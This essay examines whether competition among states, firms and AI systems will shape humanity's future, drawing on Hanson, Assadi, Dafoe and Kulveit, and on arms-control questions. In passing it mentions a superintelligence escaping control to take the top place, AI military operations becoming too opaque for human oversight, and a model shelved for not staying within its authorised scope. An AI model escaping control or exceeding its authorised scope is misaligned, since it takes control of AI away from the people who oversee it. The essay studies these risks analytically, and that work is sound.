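Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, uses "cultural drift" to mean undirected change in a society's values and norms that selection is too weak to correct. It comes from people changing their minds, often for reasons they find convincing, and it would happen in a population of any size. It belongs to the second part of Price's equation, whereas Moran's drift is chance in the first part.

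Hanson attributes human progress to people's ability to copy one another's behaviour and to selection among the behaviours they copy. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he argues that this process needs "sufficient variety and selection pressures" relative to how fast the environment changes and how fast culture changes from within. Otherwise culture drifts "into maladaption". He thinks technology and business practice still meet this condition, because many firms try different things and those that fail close. He thinks values do not, because thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then largely into one worldwide elite culture, and famine, plague and conquest now seldom destroy a whole society. The clearest symptom of drift he gives is the fall in birth rates.

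Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*) that by the time people are old, they discover that the world has changed in its roads and gadgets and "even apparently in its deepest values". It is easy to accept that people's values change. Hanson also makes the stronger claim that nothing now pushes values back when they change for the worse.

The invented trait can show how much selection it takes to hold a useful habit in place. Let *p* be the share of states that have the trait, *s* the difference in yearly risk, and *μ* the yearly chance that a state gives the trait up, and suppose that no state ever takes it up again. Selection raises the share by about *sp*(1 − *p*) a year and abandonment lowers it by *μp*. The two balance when

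1 − *p* = *μ* ÷ *s*.

With *s* at 0.1 per cent, a trait that states abandon once in 5,000 years on average ends up missing from a fifth of them. If they abandon it more often than once in a thousand years, it disappears. Among firms, with *s* at 10 per cent, a useful practice can survive being abandoned up to about once in ten years. National constitutions last nineteen years on average, so if drafters dropped a helpful provision at only one rewriting in fifty, it would be lost about once in 950 years, which is too often for selection among states to preserve it.

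The weakest assumption here is that states never reverse a change. Governments restore what they regret losing, and copy neighbours who kept it. People in every society also change each other's values through argument and example, so a norm can lose support without anybody dying. Hanson would reply that persuasive values need not help a society last. That is true, as the Italian preference for small families shows, but it doesn't follow that most persuasive changes do harm.

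Hanson's premise about variety is also open to doubt. In the World Values Survey, countries' values have moved apart since 1981 while neighbouring countries have grown more alike. The world may therefore be settling into several regional cultures rather than a monoculture, though still far fewer than the peasant cultures he has in mind.

Other critics question why fitness should be the standard. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* argued that a people may want to keep its own country and ways "just because", and should not have to justify them by their usefulness. This objection does not challenge Hanson's account of the mechanism, but it does count against his word "maladaption", since a society may knowingly choose values that make it smaller or shorter-lived.

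Hanson does not recommend returning to the old rate of elimination, but he warns on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that civilisations may go on rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". Low birth rates are a hard test of whether people can do this, because the problem can be noticed without waiting centuries. South Korean governments have spent heavily since the mid-2000s on raising the birth rate, but it fell to about 0.7 children per woman in 2023, a third of the number needed to keep the population stable.

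## Deliberate choice among great powers equipped with AI

South Korea's governments designed birth policies that did not have the result they intended. People can design a practice deliberately, but whether it works or lasts can depend on something other than their intentions. How new practices arise is therefore a separate question from why some of them stay in use.

### Design and competition

| How the practice arose | Competition decided whether it spread | People decided whether it spread |
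|---|---|---|
| Nobody designed it | A random mutation protects some bacteria from an antibiotic, and they outgrow the rest | Countries settled by custom on one side of the road, until Sweden's parliament moved traffic from left to right in 1967 |
| Somebody designed it | Piedmont's ministers drafted a constitution in 1848, and it reached Naples when Piedmont absorbed the south | Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer |

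Piedmont's constitution shows that competition can act on designed practices just as it acts on accidental ones. Design mostly improves the practices competition selects among. A minister can put three interdependent reforms into a single law, whereas mutation has to produce them one at a time.

Competition can also change states without eliminating any of them, because leaders fear defeat. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship whose speed and ten heavy guns outclassed every other ship, including Britain's own. Germany, the United States and Japan soon built similar ships, though no state had been eliminated for lacking them. Each government debated the cost and chose to pay it.

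Suppose that one of five great powers lets AI direct its forces without waiting for human approval, and that any power that keeps people in charge would then win only three wars in ten against it. The other four adopt the practice too, although none of them wants a world in which machines direct every army. The share of powers using it rises from 20 to 100 per cent while every state survives, so the whole rise falls under the second term of Price's equation, which measures change within states. If the four had refused and lost their wars one after another, every remaining great power would also have been using AI this way.

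Each of the four makes a deliberate choice, and together they reach a result that none of them wanted. One way to judge how much their wishes mattered is to imagine other leaders in their place. If almost anyone facing the same rivals would have made the same choice, the rivalry explains the result better than their wishes do.

Most states rely on technology invented abroad. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that more competition among states makes leaders more willing to pass policies that speed the adoption of technology in general, because they want to avoid being attacked or coerced.

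Fear is a less reliable guide to what works than defeat, though, because a government that copies out of fear copies what it believes would win. Germany's expensive battle fleet spent most of the First World War in port, while its submarines, which had cost far less, came closer to cutting off Britain's supplies.

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a general version of this argument in an article about technological determinism. Determinists hold that technology follows its own path and reshapes society, while constructivists hold that people shape technology to suit their interests and ideas. Dafoe argued that both can be right, depending mainly on the scale at which one looks. He explained the large-scale pattern by "military–economic adaptationism", the idea that economic and military competition limits which combinations of technology and social organisation can last.

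Tanks illustrate the difference between explaining a decade and explaining a century. In the 1930s France spread many of its tanks among the infantry, while Germany concentrated its own in armoured divisions. Those decisions depended on particular generals and ministers. Over the twentieth century, however, every major army acquired tanks, and any one general's objections are unlikely to have prevented that.

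Dafoe's mechanism works only if competition is strong enough to constrain states. Among five powers that are seldom destroyed, elimination alone is too slow and depends too much on luck, so most of the pressure has to come from leaders who expect to lose.

### Assadi's argument

Guive Assadi wrote the fullest account of where such pressure might lead while at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation then based in Oxford. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an evolutionary future as one in which, because of competition, the world develops "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". His argument has five steps:

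1. Competition has brought about some of the largest changes in history, whether or not people wanted them.
2. Uncontrolled competition could do so again, and its effects could last.
3. Only a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent this.
4. Nobody can be very confident that any of these will exist.
5. So nobody can be very confident that humanity will choose its future.

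The definition of an evolutionary future excludes some similar cases. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody still counts as chosen if it lay within what the leading actors would have accepted. Competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as a market or an election, can be part of a chosen future. An evolutionary future also does not have to be bad. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi adds that the test applies beforehand, so even if competition changes people until they like the result, that does not mean anyone chose it.

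Assadi's historical example is farming. It yields more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and suffered more disease. Assadi offers this as a plausible reading of the evidence rather than a settled one. The spread of farming is also a better case of natural selection than most of modern history provides, because farming communities grew and founded new ones, which great powers rarely do.

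A world government could ban a practice that gives its users an advantage. It might form by consent, perhaps as national elites merge into one, or by conquest if one country's economy far outgrew the others. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15, and a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to 95. But the second jump is much larger than the first. Britain's output rose from 1/99 of the rest of the world's to 15/85, about seventeenfold. The same rise from 15 per cent would bring a country to about 76 per cent, and reaching 95 would take more than a hundredfold rise. Either share might be enough for conquest, but Assadi notes that nuclear weapons could let a coalition with 5 per cent of world output hold out against the rest. No world government has ever existed, and he points out that even one that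 lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a small part of the Earth's habitable future.

Strong coordination can work without any government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered places. They drew lots for starting positions and moved along one place each day. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves, which was easier because a fisher arriving at his place could see whether someone else was in it.

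The third condition, a strong defensive advantage, lets a community ignore its rivals. Before outsiders had ships that could reach them, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean did not have to compete with farmers. For great powers the nearest equivalent is a nuclear force that no enemy can destroy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that AI could remove that protection by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers or building a leak-proof missile defence. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could work even against an AI far more capable than people.

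Assadi turns these conditions into a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given that) × P(no defensive advantage, given both).

He gives no figures of his own. If the three probabilities were 70, 60 and 50 per cent, their product would be 21 per cent. He would reduce this to account for the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first, so a combined 10 per cent chance of those would leave about 19 per cent.

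Under the formula, dismissing the possibility requires confidence, though perhaps less than Assadi suggests. Someone who gives each condition an 80 per cent chance of arising, even if the earlier ones have failed to arise, puts the possibility at 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. But 80 per cent would be a bold estimate for a lasting defensive advantage, because experts disagree about what AI would do to nuclear deterrence.

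The inequality also assumes that competition is bound to win wherever all three conditions are missing. The world today has no government and only patchy coordination, yet Assadi thinks it shows more "choice and mimicry than selection and differential proliferation". For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and cheap energy would help them compete. He gives two reasons why such freedom may not last. If population catches up with production, people near subsistence might have little to spare for practices that make them less competitive. And technology now changes too quickly for institutions suited to one stage to spread before the next, but they might have time if invention slowed.

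Natural selection among states would take many centuries, because so few of them die. Assadi's most worrying example therefore involves digital minds that do most of the world's work and copy themselves. If one type of software multiplied 10 per cent faster each month than its competitors, its share would rise from 1 to 99 per cent in about eight years. Great powers might change very little as states while the software running them evolved quickly.

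### Whether AI could hold a state's goals fixed

AI might also allow people to choose their future. Assadi considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do almost all human labour more cheaply or more effectively than people. If AGI systems made a state's main decisions and enforced its laws, and their own goals never changed, the state's goals need not change either. He counts this as humanity choosing its future, provided some group of humans picked the goals.

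He gives several reasons why the goals might last. Writing preserves only part of what the writer meant, and books get lost, whereas digital systems can hold far more detail and correct copying errors. Human leaders die, and their successors often disagree with them. An AI system need not age, and engineers can copy it or restore an earlier version if its goals shift.

States are poor subjects for natural selection partly because they often rewrite their constitutions and reverse their strategic cultures. A great power with fixed goals would keep its traits long enough for an advantage or a handicap to show. Fixing goals would therefore stop values from drifting within a state but make selection among states easier. A government that locked in a disadvantageous commitment, such as refusing AI-directed weapons, might lose influence to rivals without one.

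Robin Hanson doubts that design can override competition for long. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, he writes that plans have often changed the details of history, but that competition and selection best explain its general trends. Yet people who imagine hopeful futures tend to imagine designed ones. H. G. Wells based the dystopia of *The Time Machine* on selection and the utopia of *Things to Come* on conscious planning. Hanson traces this preference to our foraging ancestors, who he says made important decisions by consensus.

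His main objection is that the complex structures people build to restrain competition decay with time, which he calls "rot". He argues that the groups foragers coordinated were too small to show it. A world government strong enough to manage competition would probably prevent people from settling other star systems, because distant colonies would escape its control. He expects it would then slowly rot and drag civilisation down with it, with no competitor left to replace it.

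Hanson's post claims that institutions rot but does little to demonstrate it. The short lives of constitutions fit the claim, but wars and coups that had little to do with decay could also explain them. Assadi's backups would solve part of the problem, since a stored copy can restore a rule that officials have forgotten or corrupted, but a copy can't adapt an old rule to new conditions. The text of the American constitution has survived intact, yet Americans have still had to amend it 27 times. AI systems that could reinterpret their instructions as the world changed might cope better, but their goals could shift with each reinterpretation.

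### What states need in order to learn

Choosing a future also requires leaders who can tell which choices work. Jason Sharman doubts both that war selects among states and that states learn much from it. To learn well, a state needs feedback on its actions, conditions that change slowly, causes it can identify, an incentive to learn, and the ability to apply what it has learned. AI would affect each of these differently.

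Great powers get little feedback because they rarely fight each other. The last war between two of them was in Korea, where Chinese and American troops fought from 1950 to 1953. AI could simulate thousands of wars, and some writers surveyed by Rendall and colleagues expect it to make fewer errors of judgement than emotional, overloaded humans. But a simulated war tests a plan only against the assumptions in the simulation. Rendall and colleagues also quote James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, who warns that systems trained on human data will carry the biases of states and designers.

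AI could do the most harm to states' learning by speeding up technological change. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that, if AI keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down, a century of technological progress in a decade "seems likely". At that pace, a lesson from a war ten years ago would be as dated as one from the 1920s is now. Sceptics reply that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which would slow the change and leave more time to learn from it.

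AI could search the historical record for causes more thoroughly than any scholar, but it would still have only about fifty conquests since 1816 to study, many of which happened together. If AI ran the next war, people could find that war's causes harder to follow. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that, as AI systems take over military control, operations will become too opaque and complex for meaningful human oversight to be practical.

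Milner and Solstad's argument implies that governments in danger already have an incentive to learn, but danger alone does not ensure that they do. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Japan modernised its state after 1868 while Qing China failed to, though both faced the same Western powers. Japan abolished its feudal domains in 1871 and introduced conscription two years later. China bought warships and built arsenals, then lost a war to Japan in 1895. When the emperor ordered sweeping reforms in 1898, the Empress Dowager Cixi ended them after about a hundred days.

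An administration staffed by obedient AI would have been more likely to carry out the emperor's edicts, and AI would probably help governments most with implementation. But some orders and procedures should not be followed. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* asks whether AI systems in control of dangerous weapons could leave room for humans to disobey.

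### States whose AI does as it is told

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed human work.

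AI could end states' dependence on their people for taxes. Workers' pay has made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century. Suppose a government taxes all income at 30 per cent, and machines then reduce the workers' share to 10 per cent of an economy of the same size. Tax revenue stays the same, but the share that comes from workers falls from 60 per cent to 10, so the government depends on them much less. Kulveit and colleagues expect states funded by AI profits to have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. An AI-run army would also remove the need for willing soldiers. Past tyrannies still depended on people, which limited how far they could neglect them.

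Kulveit and colleagues also expect these changes to reinforce one another. A state might try to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers could use their wealth to influence the state and public opinion. People would struggle to resist because each institution they might turn to would be under similar pressure. Aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions would therefore not be enough.

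Kulveit and colleagues argue that, under competition, those who resist the pressure to replace people with AI "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". How soon depends on who is competing. Firms close often, so one that kept human managers could soon disappear if they made it less profitable. Elections and coups can remove a reluctant politician within a few years. At recent rates of state death, a great power could keep people in charge for centuries, unless its leaders feared defeat enough to give way. Selection among firms and politicians is therefore more likely than selection among states to change a country's practices.

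*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* applies the argument to armed forces. According to the paper, military leaders who compare human-controlled forces with AI systems that are faster, possibly cheaper and free of human limitations will inevitably replace the humans. Its unusual remedy is for each country to insist that its *adversaries* keep people in control of their forces. A government might accept this rule for itself so that its rivals will too, because it fears a rival's automated army more than it values having one.

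*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Advanced chips come from long supply chains that need stable governments and skilled people, so a state whose institutions decayed might fall behind instead of pulling ahead. In that case, competition would select against the most reckless automation, but it would not protect people from automation that worked.

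Rendall and colleagues list being overtaken by a rival and losing control of AI as separate dangers of an AI race. A state could therefore fall behind even if every AI system obeyed its owners. If competition among great powers rewards influence, as Matthew Rendall argued earlier, a cautious state could stay safe, as Sweden did, while having less and less say over a world run by others' machines. The winner of a race to superintelligence might replace international anarchy with a hierarchy under itself. But a superintelligence that escaped control could take the top place instead, which would end selection among states without any state winning.

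### Whether rivals can choose together

Rivals may fail to stop a competition even if they dislike where it is leading. Assadi, following Fearon, describes two obstacles. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that it cannot safely reveal. The United States could hardly prove that its submarines would survive an attack without helping an enemy find them. The second is the difficulty of committing to an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed land accordingly. The division makes the first country stronger, so it can demand more, and nothing binds it to the original agreement.

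AI might reduce both obstacles. Rendall and colleagues note that it could help monitor arms control agreements and might let countries bind themselves. Assadi describes a proposal for "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. He doubts that the builders could trust one another's work, and cites a 2015 programming contest that asked entrants to write deceptive software for verifying nuclear disarmament. The winning program looked harmless to expert readers, but in a real inspection it could pass an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so its user could have got credit for dismantling fakes.

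AI is also harder to inspect than warheads. Satellites can count missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as one counts planes, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A rough calculation shows how good monitoring would have to be. If keeping an agreement is worth zero, cheating undetected gains a state *G*, and getting caught costs it *L*, the state does better to comply when the chance of detection is at least

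*G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

When the gain *G* and the loss *L* are equal, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough. If leaders believe that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the world, *G* might be nine times *L*, and the required chance of detection would be 90 per cent. This belief makes agreement harder even if it is mistaken.

In September 2026 companies and governments began to discuss restraint openly. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, head of its rival OpenAI, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. The evaluators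 could make each company's claims easier to check, but neither promise limited how fast the companies could develop AI.

Other leaders still described AI as a contest. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who wanted measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". On 25 September, after Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing calls the dialogue the China–U.S. AI Dialogue, and the next exchange is due by November. The announcement committed the two governments to talk but set no limit on what either may build.

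Four days later Trump and executives of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". Individual companies have shown more restraint than that. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved an October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. Two days later Google announced a new frontier model, although with restricted access. OpenAI's decision shows that a company can give up a competitive advantage when it fears its own product, but Google's announcement shows that its rivals need not wait.

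These are weak signs of joint choice, since governments and companies could do all of this while competing as hard as before. A limit that required both sides to give something up, and that each could verify, would be much stronger evidence. Rendall and colleagues think such a limit is still possible because China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, fear of a Chinese sprint could lead American leaders to start a race, and China might then join in response.
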